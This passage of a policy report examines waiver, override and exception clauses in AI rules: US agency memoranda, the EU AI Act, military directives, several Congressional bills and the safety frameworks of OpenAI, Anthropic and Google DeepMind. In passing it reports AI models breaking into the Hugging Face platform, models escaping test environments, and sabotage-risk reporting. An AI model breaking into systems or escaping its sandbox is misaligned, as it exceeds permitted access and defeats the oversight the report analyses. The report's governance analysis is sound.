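In 2024, deciding that a system presumed to be covered was not covered took about as much work as granting a waiver. The chief AI officer had to make the decision personally, base it on a written risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 removed those three requirements for such decisions but left waivers as burdensome as before. Its main text requires the chief AI officer to provide the decisions only on request, although a table at the end of the memorandum lists them among the matters to report to OMB each year.

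Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision. However, OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) had a separate section on reporting these decisions, whereas the 2025 guidance has one only for waivers. An agency may end up publishing little, as Customs and Border Protection's unexplained downgrade shows.

The small number of waivers fits the earlier model, in which officials choose the easiest way out of a requirement, and resembles the State Department's refusal to decide whether Egypt had had a coup. In 2024, when relabelling was harder, the easiest way out was an extension, and agencies took 206. There is no published count of waivers for 2024, so nobody can test whether they became rarer when relabelling became easier.

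Few systems seem to have left by these routes around the deadline. In April, FedScoop identified eight that agencies had relabelled, retired or moved back a stage, and Homeland Security added several in July. But some of those handle data on the faces, visas and movements of large numbers of people, so the count understates what is at stake.

Agencies could also miss the deadline, which was even easier. The memorandum requires them to stop using a system that lacks the safeguards, but it sets no penalty for continuing. Homeland Security published nothing for three months, and NASA openly reported that its safeguards were unfinished. Without a penalty, an official has little reason to sign a waiver, which would draw attention to the gap and require evidence to justify it. This is probably the best explanation for why some systems kept their label but still lacked the safeguards.

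Staff cuts may make waivers more attractive. In October, Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department had described human oversight that way. If a department cannot provide enough people to supervise a high-impact system it needs, the second ground for a waiver might apply. The public could at least learn from a published waiver which system was running without the required supervision.

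### Homeland Security's own waiver

A new Homeland Security directive on AI, which took effect in September 2026, has a much broader waiver. The department's chief AI officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). One ban covers improper large-scale surveillance of individuals and improper predictions of their emotions or behaviour.

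Bowman told Wilkinson that the officer can lift a ban indefinitely, without informing Congress or the public and without a separate check by the department's privacy and civil rights staff. A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so the chief AI officer should still need one of the two grounds, and have to report to OMB, to waive a safeguard that M-25-21 requires. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that the consistency requirement would restrain anyone, because a competent officer could write a justification that explained away any conflict.

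The clause matters most for rules that the department has imposed on itself, because M-25-21 doesn't require it to report waivers of those rules. In September, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible crime or fraud before it happens. An ICE spokesperson said the agency would assess any AI used under the contract against the directive. If the assessment found that a use was banned, the department could rewrite the directive, and the change would probably become public, or the chief AI officer could sign a waiver that nobody has to publish.

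## Override provisions in AI statutes, bills and military directives

Homeland Security can waive the AI directive it wrote, but a legislature has to settle in advance who may depart from its rules. The European Union did this in its AI Act of 2024. The Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help police assess evidence. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on data quality, accuracy, human oversight and similar matters. Article 46, a derogation, lets a national authority allow a system onto the market before the provider has finished the assessment.

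### Article 46 step by step

*Article 46* of the EU AI Act lets a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products on sale obey the law, authorise a specific AI system before its conformity assessment is finished. The authority must receive a reasoned request, and there must be exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorisation covers only that country and lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. The article sets no maximum length for that period, but the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

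The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so it can excuse a provider from finishing the usual procedure but not from meeting those requirements. The Affordable Care Act's waiver is similar.

The practical difficulty is that, in an emergency, an authority would have to reach within days a conclusion that the unfinished assessment was supposed to support. It might do the work properly, or it might sign because it wanted the system in use, much as President Biden certified Russia's efforts on child soldiers to keep the space station supplied.

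The authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified. If another member state objects, or the Commission thinks the authorisation breaks EU law or rests on an unfounded conclusion, the Commission consults the country and companies involved and decides whether the authorisation is justified. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it.

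The Commission can end an authorisation by its own decision, whereas the US Congress, since *Chadha*, can end a waiver only by passing a law, which the president can veto. The Commission's check is weaker for police systems, because the authority may leave sensitive operational data out of its notice. The article also sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and does not suspend the authorisation in the meantime.

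Article 46 may matter for only a few kinds of system. Most providers of high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so they can avoid a delay by working faster. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, who may have a backlog. Providers of AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can use only the derogations in the laws on those products.

### Acting first and asking afterwards

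In urgent cases, Article 46 also lets police and civil protection authorities start using an unassessed system and ask for authorisation later. Article 5 has a similar provision for real-time facial recognition.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act generally forbids police to identify people in public places by scanning their faces live. A member state may pass a law allowing it for a few purposes: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. The police still normally need permission for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority, but in an urgent case they may begin without it.

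| | Article 46, urgent route | Article 5, urgent route |
|---|---|---|
| What officials may do | Put an unassessed high-risk system into service | Start real-time facial recognition in a public place |
| Legal standard | Urgency, with exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety | Urgency, and strict necessity for one of the permitted purposes |
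| Who decides afterwards | Market surveillance authority | Judge or independent administrative authority |
| Deadline for asking | During or after use, "without undue delay" | 24 hours |
| After a refusal | Stop at once and discard all results and outputs | Stop at once and delete all data, results and outputs |
| Who receives notice | Commission and other member states, if the authority grants the request | Market surveillance and data protection authorities |

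Police must discard the system's results if a judge rejects their claim of an emergency, which gives them a reason not to claim one unless they expect to be able to defend it. Secretary of State Pompeo faced no such risk when he declared an emergency to release arms sales in 2019, because nobody had the power to decide afterwards that there had been no emergency.

Discarding data is a limited remedy. If police have already stopped someone because of a false match, deleting the match does not undo the stop, and the officers will remember what they saw. The 24-hour deadline in Article 5 is better than the wording of Article 46, under which police could put off the request for authorisation for some time before anyone could show that the delay was undue.

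Article 5 should also produce better figures than most waiver clauses. National authorities must report each year on the use of these systems, including how many authorisation requests judges and other authorities decided and the outcomes. The Commission then publishes combined figures, which would show the approval rate. A high rate could mean either that police are careful about what they request or that judges are lenient.

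### Why Article 46 has little record of use

As of December 2026, hardly anyone needs Article 46, because providers do not yet have a legal duty to finish a conformity assessment. The duties that Article 46 relaxes were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before then through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for free-standing high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

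The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing conformity. These were good reasons, since a company cannot pass an assessment that nobody is ready to carry out. But the amendment extends the deadline for every high-risk system, and free-standing systems got 16 extra months whether or not their providers needed them.

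Article 46 could have dealt with some of these cases individually, but only for providers with an exceptional public reason, and a late technical standard does not qualify. An authority that received a large number of requests from ordinary companies would have had to refuse nearly all of them or interpret the legal test so loosely that it meant little.

The amendment also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. This standing exemption should do less harm than the delay, because the Council of the European Union requires that the level of protection stay the same, while nothing replaces the duties that the delay postpones.

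The bans in Article 5 of the Act and the urgent route for facial recognition have applied since February 2025. Since December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people without their consent. This ban has no waiver either, but it exempts, for example, police investigating crimes and testers checking whether a system complies with the ban.

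The duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models, have applied since August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them and reduce the dangers they find. These developers cannot use Article 46, which covers only high-risk systems. A developer whose model crosses the Act's threshold for computing power can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. Providers of high-risk systems can avoid their duties more easily. A provider that concludes its system poses no significant risk in practice can document that conclusion and treat the system as not high-risk. American agencies used the same kind of reclassification far more often than waivers, but in Europe the company makes the first decision.

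### The exclusion for military and national-security AI

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes any AI system sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A government that can call its purpose "national security" therefore does not need a derogation. Because this is a standing exemption, its use will leave no record.

The exclusion covers private companies as well as public bodies. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) explains that it therefore arguably conflicts with the case law of the EU's highest court. In a 2020 ruling on the communications data that governments make phone and internet companies keep, the court held that only purely governmental activities fall outside EU law, which applies once a government involves private firms. Member states responded by trying to write a broader exclusion into a planned privacy law in 2021,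 and then put almost the same words into the AI Act. A future ruling could narrow the exclusion again.

Campaign groups fear that governments will use the exclusion well beyond real threats to the state, for example at borders. This worry is reasonable because the definitions overlap. The court describes a threat to national security as serious and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security concerns the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder. Terrorism can fall under both. An interior ministry that wants an unassessed system to predict riots could therefore avoid having to request an authorisation, which the Commission can cancel, by describing the purpose as national security instead of public security.

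Vogiatzoglou still doubts that governments will gain much from the exclusion. It applies only to exclusive use, so the Act covers any system that police also use for ordinary law enforcement. Security agencies depend on commercial developers, who would have to build and maintain a separate version for them. Data protection law also continues to apply to personal data obtained from private companies or the police. The point about separate versions is weaker for frontier AI, because American developers already offer special versions of their models to defence and intelligence customers.

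### Autonomous weapons and national-security AI in the US

The EU excludes military AI from its rules, whereas the American military has rules that can be waived. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before the forces receive it. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The directive exempts some weapons in advance, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

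The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, a term the directive does not define. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and requires no substitute review, but the Deputy Secretary cannot waive the legal review, in which military lawyers check that the weapon is lawful. Protecting one duty from waiver is a simple form of fallback obligation. Lawyers outside the chain of officials who want the weapon must still examine it, although they work for the same department.

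A waiver makes sense here because a force under drone attack may need a countermeasure within weeks. But an autonomous weapon stays in the arsenal after the urgent need has passed, and since the waiver has no end date, nobody has to submit the weapon for the review it missed.

The Pentagon has not published the number of reviews or waivers, so the public cannot calculate how often waivers are used. Recent defence authorisation acts require it to report to Congress on the approval of lethal autonomous weapons and to notify Congress of waivers under the directive. These reports and notices go to committees, and the public may see little of them.

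The directive is also only a department policy. In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum created a board to remove barriers to the military's use of AI, with authority to waive requirements that do not come from a statute. The board may therefore be able to waive the directive's requirements. If so, officials have a second way to bypass the senior review, one that does not require an urgent military need.

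President Biden's White House issued a framework for other national-security AI in October 2024. It bans a few uses and requires safeguards for high-impact ones, as the OMB memoranda do for civilian agencies. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard on grounds close to those in M-25-21, or because complying would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Unlike Homeland Security's waiver, this one does not extend to the bans. No count of these waivers is public either. The framework's standing has been uncertain since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order it grew out of and told officials to review the policies made under that order.

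A statute would be harder to set aside. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act in June 2026 to limit the Pentagon's use of AI in lethal strikes, UPI reported in *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. The bill would set guardrails for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and for AI surveillance systems.

### The SANDBOX Act

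The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, relies more heavily on waivers than any other AI bill in Congress. A company could apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have a federal regulation waived or modified for its AI product. It would have to describe the expected benefits, the risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it planned to reduce those risks. The office would pass the application to the agency responsible for the regulation, which would decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

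A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a maximum of ten years. An agency that missed its deadline would count as having no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the director of the White House office, who could reverse the refusal, a power this report classes as an override, separate from the waiver itself.

A company that receives a waiver would also have to report harmful incidents. Cruz argues that developers need room to test products that are subject to rules written before AI existed, and that a record of successful waivers would show Congress which rules to repeal. Consumer groups such as Public Citizen object that the bill would make safety rules optional for companies that apply for waivers.

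Most of the override's effect might come without anyone using it, as in Lohmann's central-bank model. An agency that expects the White House to reverse a refusal has good reason to approve the waiver itself. The published record would then show many agency approvals and few reversals, as if agencies and the White House agreed. The agency has the expertise on its own regulation, while the White House office exists partly to promote new technology.

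The bill covers regulations, not statutes. At present these are mostly rules on medicine, transport, finance and other fields in which companies use AI. The bill could matter more for frontier AI if Congress also passed a law that left the details of developers' duties to regulations, because those might be open to waiver.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version introduced in July, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes more duties on larger ones. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, generally within 72 hours. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest must hire a licensed independent verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

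No one in the government can waive these duties for a developer. A waiver is less necessary in the bill than in the invented AI clause, because a developer can release a model without anyone's approval. Three other provisions give developers some of the flexibility that a waiver would.

A developer can defer publishing its report on a model that it supplies confidentially for security or national-security reasons. It must still send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new position, no later than the release. This is a good fallback obligation because the regulator still gets the information withheld from the public. However, the deferral has no fixed end date. It lasts until the developer first releases the model without confidentiality obligations, which may never happen.

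The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain kinds of misuse or loss of control. It excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a developer's framework would not have to cover what the armed forces might lawfully do with its model. This exclusion is narrower than the EU's, because the developer's other duties for that model remain.

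Developers may get the most useful flexibility from the framework itself. A developer sets its own risk thresholds, subject to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, and can later change those thresholds. It must publish a justification within 30 days after a material change. A developer whose new model exceeds a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, release the model and publish its reasons afterwards, avoiding the penalty of up to $1 million a day that breaking the framework could bring. How much this matters would depend on the minimum requirements and on the verifier, which must report weaknesses it finds in the framework.

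### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power reverses the usual waiver clause. Developers may build and release models by default, but the Secretary of Commerce can suspend that freedom in a particular case if a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The restriction must include reasons and an end date, and it lapses if the Secretary does nothing.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The table shows the schedule if the developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day.

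| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order and its basis to Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | Latest date on which a final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

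A final order needs a written finding with supporting facts and, if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, but only on a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". That wording alone would not stop officials from copying the previous finding, as they did with the embassy waivers, but the developer would have a strong reason to object and can challenge each renewal in court.

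The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect, and cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. On the timetable above, the Secretary has five days between the decision and the lapse of the provisional order. If the department missed that deadline, it would lose the power to stop the model on those facts, however dangerous the model was. The State Department has missed such deadlines with its child-soldier lists, and under this bill the public would bear the risk of a delay.

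Courts could not review a provisional order before a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. They could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. A company that disobeyed an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully disobeyed one could go to prison for up to ten years.

The section would also be the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Its sponsors may have been thinking of the export-control order that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the government had improvised, using legal powers meant for other purposes and giving the company no due process. Bullock thought this was a serious problem even if the decision itself was right.

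The exclusivity clause covers only restrictions based "in whole or in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to avoid the hearing and the deadlines could give another reason, such as the danger of foreign access to a model whose likely harm was below $1 billion. The developer could sue and argue that the stated reason was a pretext, but a court would probably defer to a national-security justification.

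The bill does much less to prevent the opposite failure, in which the Secretary should act but doesn't. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary does not have to reply. The bill requires written reasons for issuing an order or refusing a developer's request to lift one, but not for ignoring a referral. The half-yearly reports to Congress must list orders but need not list referrals that led to no action. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary about a finding but does not need that official's agreement.

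A political appointee can thus effectively override the safety experts by staying silent, as the State Department did over the coup in Egypt. Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. Bullock still saw value in creating a legal structure that a more willing official could use later.

Bullock was writing about a much longer discussion draft that preceded the bill, and also complained that the draft did not make clear what happened when an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. The July bill clarifies this only partly. The developer must describe what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier must give an opinion on whether that is enough. But the listed penalties are for failing to report or cooperate, not for rejecting the advice. Unless a catastrophe is imminent, the developer therefore largely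 decides for itself whether to fix inadequate precautions.

Supporters think the bill's light structure is its strength. Representative Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, said it concentrates oversight on the largest developers and gives them "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Companies also have fewer government decisions to lobby against if the government cannot refuse a release in ordinary circumstances.

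Representative Lori Trahan, the leading Democrat behind the bill, released a revised version in November. It adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Approval before release

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of the bill on 3 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In a September article, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

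Under a licensing law, an override becomes much more important because the agency can refuse a license. A refused developer would have strong reason to appeal to the White House, perhaps arguing that a Chinese competitor was about to release something similar. Even if the law gave the President no formal way to reverse a refusal, the President could still press the agency to approve the license or replace its head with someone more willing to do so. The agency could also relax its review policy without granting any waivers, as the Commerce Department did for AI chips.

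The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, combines standing duties with an emergency power. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The sponsors' outline includes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs said companies now "write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, stressed clear rules and outside checks on the companies' work.

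Evaluators inside a company would make it harder for a Secretary to quietly ignore a danger, because government staff would have seen it themselves. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so until then the government would still depend on its existing powers.

The new versions of the three bills would also leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer would still have to obey those laws if a federal official waived a duty or declined to act on a warning. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have barred states from imposing their own duties on developers in matters such as risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Critics objected strongly to these limits on state law, and the November revision sets a federal minimum instead. California proposed its own emergency shutdown power the same month, so the state might still be able to act if the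 Commerce Secretary ignored a verifier's referral.

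## Exception clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would set its own risk thresholds. The leading AI companies already do this in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the safeguards they require before training or releasing more capable models. The companies also write the exceptions to these frameworks. The most disputed is the *competitor clause*, which lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them.

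### Who can overrule the safety staff

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is released. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, which can include "accepting any residual risks". The chief executive can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its advice.

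The chief executive can override the group without meeting a legal standard, such as finding that there is an emergency, and without explaining why the group was wrong. Company leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework sets no deadline for telling the board that the chief executive has rejected the group's advice. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, so they might learn of an override before the public does.

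Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, jointly approve a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes the dangers of the company's models and explains whether the benefits justify them. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

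The procedure is stricter if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. The report must compare rivals' safeguards with Anthropic's, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

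This is the closest the current policy comes to a waiver procedure. It requires a certification with specified contents, approved by people who did not write the report. But it applies only if marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, and the policy does not specify who judges that. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who settles questions of interpretation, would presumably do so, and could avoid the extra approvals by deciding that the role was minor.

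### From an emergency clause to a competitor clause

Anthropic (2023) promised in its first policy to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only after consulting governments, and it would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

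The legal standard in Anthropic's exception clause was as strict as any in American sanctions law. The clause had no time limit or fallback obligation, and it required Anthropic to consult governments, though not to get their consent. But an ordinary commercial rival could hardly have triggered it. Under a footnote, a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

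By May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covered the case where another developer passes a dangerous threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own addition to the risk would be small, an argument that an earlier footnote had rejected.

A month earlier, OpenAI had adopted a competitor clause with more conditions. The company announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this sentence drew particular criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

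| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world |
| Certification of fact | "Rigorously confirm" that this has happened | None required |
| Certification of judgement | The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | None required, though the clause assumes that Anthropic's added risk is small |
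| Public notice | Acknowledge the adjustment | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's own |
| Fallback obligation | Stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove it | Invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate |
| Time limit | None | None |

OpenAI's first two conditions are certifications, because someone has to establish a fact about a rival and then judge the risk. But nobody has to sign them, and no outsider has to agree. The duty to stay more protective is a fallback obligation, and the promise to share information gives outsiders some way to check it. Anthropic's fallback obligation is a duty to lobby. Successful lobbying might eventually reduce the danger from every developer, but it would not make Anthropic's own model safer in the meantime.

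OpenAI's fallback also has a weakness, because the protection it requires depends on the rival's safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts to misuse a model and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could lower its own to 41% and still be more protective. If the rival had no safeguards, almost any safeguards would meet the requirement.

The judgement about overall risk is supposed to prevent such a fall, but companies can make it most easily when the rival's model is most dangerous. Criminals who can already use a powerful unguarded model gain relatively little from a second one, so OpenAI could argue that relaxing its own safeguards would hardly matter. Several companies could make the same argument one after another, and the added risks would add up, as President Obama's Iran waivers did. If four companies each added 5% to the risk, each could call its own share small, although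 together they would have raised it by 20%.

Neither clause would require OpenAI or Anthropic to restore its safeguards if the rival later fixed its own, even though the reason for the exception would then be gone.

Google DeepMind attached even fewer conditions in its February 2025 framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That wording would let the company hold back a safeguard without confirming anything about a particular rival or keeping its own safeguards stronger than that rival's.

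### Interim measures

Anthropic's 2025 policy also had a much better drafted exception for safeguards that were not ready in time. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the third, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary ones.

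The temporary safeguards had to give "the same level of assurance" as the standard they replaced. Anthropic might, for example, block a model's answers on dangerous subjects or store its weights on an isolated network. The two officials had to share their plan with the board and the Trust. If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was met.

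The Affordable Care Act's waiver has the same structure. Anthropic's clause also specified what would happen if the substitute failed, so the officials could not leave the gap open. The clause's weakness was that the same two officials judged whether the substitute was equivalent. Anthropic's current policy has no comparable section because the company no longer promises to meet a fixed list of safeguards before it develops more dangerous models.

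### No announced use

No company seems to have announced that it was relaxing a safeguard under a competitor clause. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses both required a public acknowledgement, so a company that followed its own clause would have left a record. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

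In August 2026, OpenAI could have made an exception to its rules but mostly applied them. Tests of an unreleased model, Astra, suggested that it might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

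Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A rival without such monitoring would avoid that overhead, and a competitor clause is meant to relieve this kind of pressure.

Constantin also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In 2025 the company had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Instead, it was revising its rules for Critical models when it already had a model that probably fell under them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day as Constantin's report, presented the changes as strengthening the framework in response to Astra and to an earlier incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The changes may well strengthen it, but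 a company in this position has to decide how strict to be while knowing which of its own products stricter rules would delay.

### Amending the framework instead

A company can change its safety framework itself, whereas an official who finds a statute inconvenient has to waive it, evade it or persuade the legislature to change it. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

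Many of the changes were harmless or made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Other changes relaxed requirements that Anthropic had failed to meet or would soon have to meet.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found four shortfalls, which it still lists on its updates page (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had not designed its tests in one field to give the required safety margin, which was meant to catch a model well before it became dangerous. Anthropic judged that none of the shortfalls had made its models significantly less safe. Its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. The company said that the old interval had led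 to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence.

Both explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting even a three-day delay. But a waiver would have excused the late test without changing the three-month rule, while the amendment relaxed the rule for every later model.

Anthropic made two more amendments shortly before 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 safeguards. On 31 March it dropped a 2023 promise to define the tests for the next safety level before developing a model at the current one. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

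The second amendment took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which was supposed to protect a model's weights from theft by, among others, Anthropic's own employees. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and so the employees best placed to steal the weights. A footnote defined these insiders as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

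Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the main danger from such a model was that large numbers of people would use it without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, than through theft by one of a few employees. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a company should not weaken a safety requirement just before it has to meet it.

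Anthropic may have judged the danger correctly but chosen the wrong procedure. It could have used the interim measures, which applied if it could not meet a security standard in time. They would have required it to show that a substitute was equally protective, or else to withdraw the model or delete its weights. Anthropic amended the standard instead, so it did not have to meet these requirements or try to meet the older standard, and people outside the company cannot tell whether it could have met that standard.

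### The end of the unilateral promise

The largest amendment came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

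Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The world might then be less safe than if Anthropic had continued.

Critics replied that Anthropic had made an unconditional promise conditional, and that it could have written a conditional promise in 2023 if it had meant one. The 2023 text supports them. In it, Anthropic rejected comparisons with rivals and undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Employees, customers and lawmakers who relied on the policy had good reason to think that the company would pause even if its rivals did not.

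Anthropic could also have kept the promise and used its competitor clause if needed. That clause applied only once a particular rival had passed a threshold without proper safeguards, or was about to. Five months after the rewrite, according to Anthropic, the situation it feared had still not arisen. The company had therefore set aside its commitment for all future cases without finding that any of them met the condition for an exception.

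The old commitment was becoming harder to keep. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Under the policy at the time, the company had to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which was much of what the policy required above the threshold. The next threshold for AI research was far more demanding because it required security against theft by governments.

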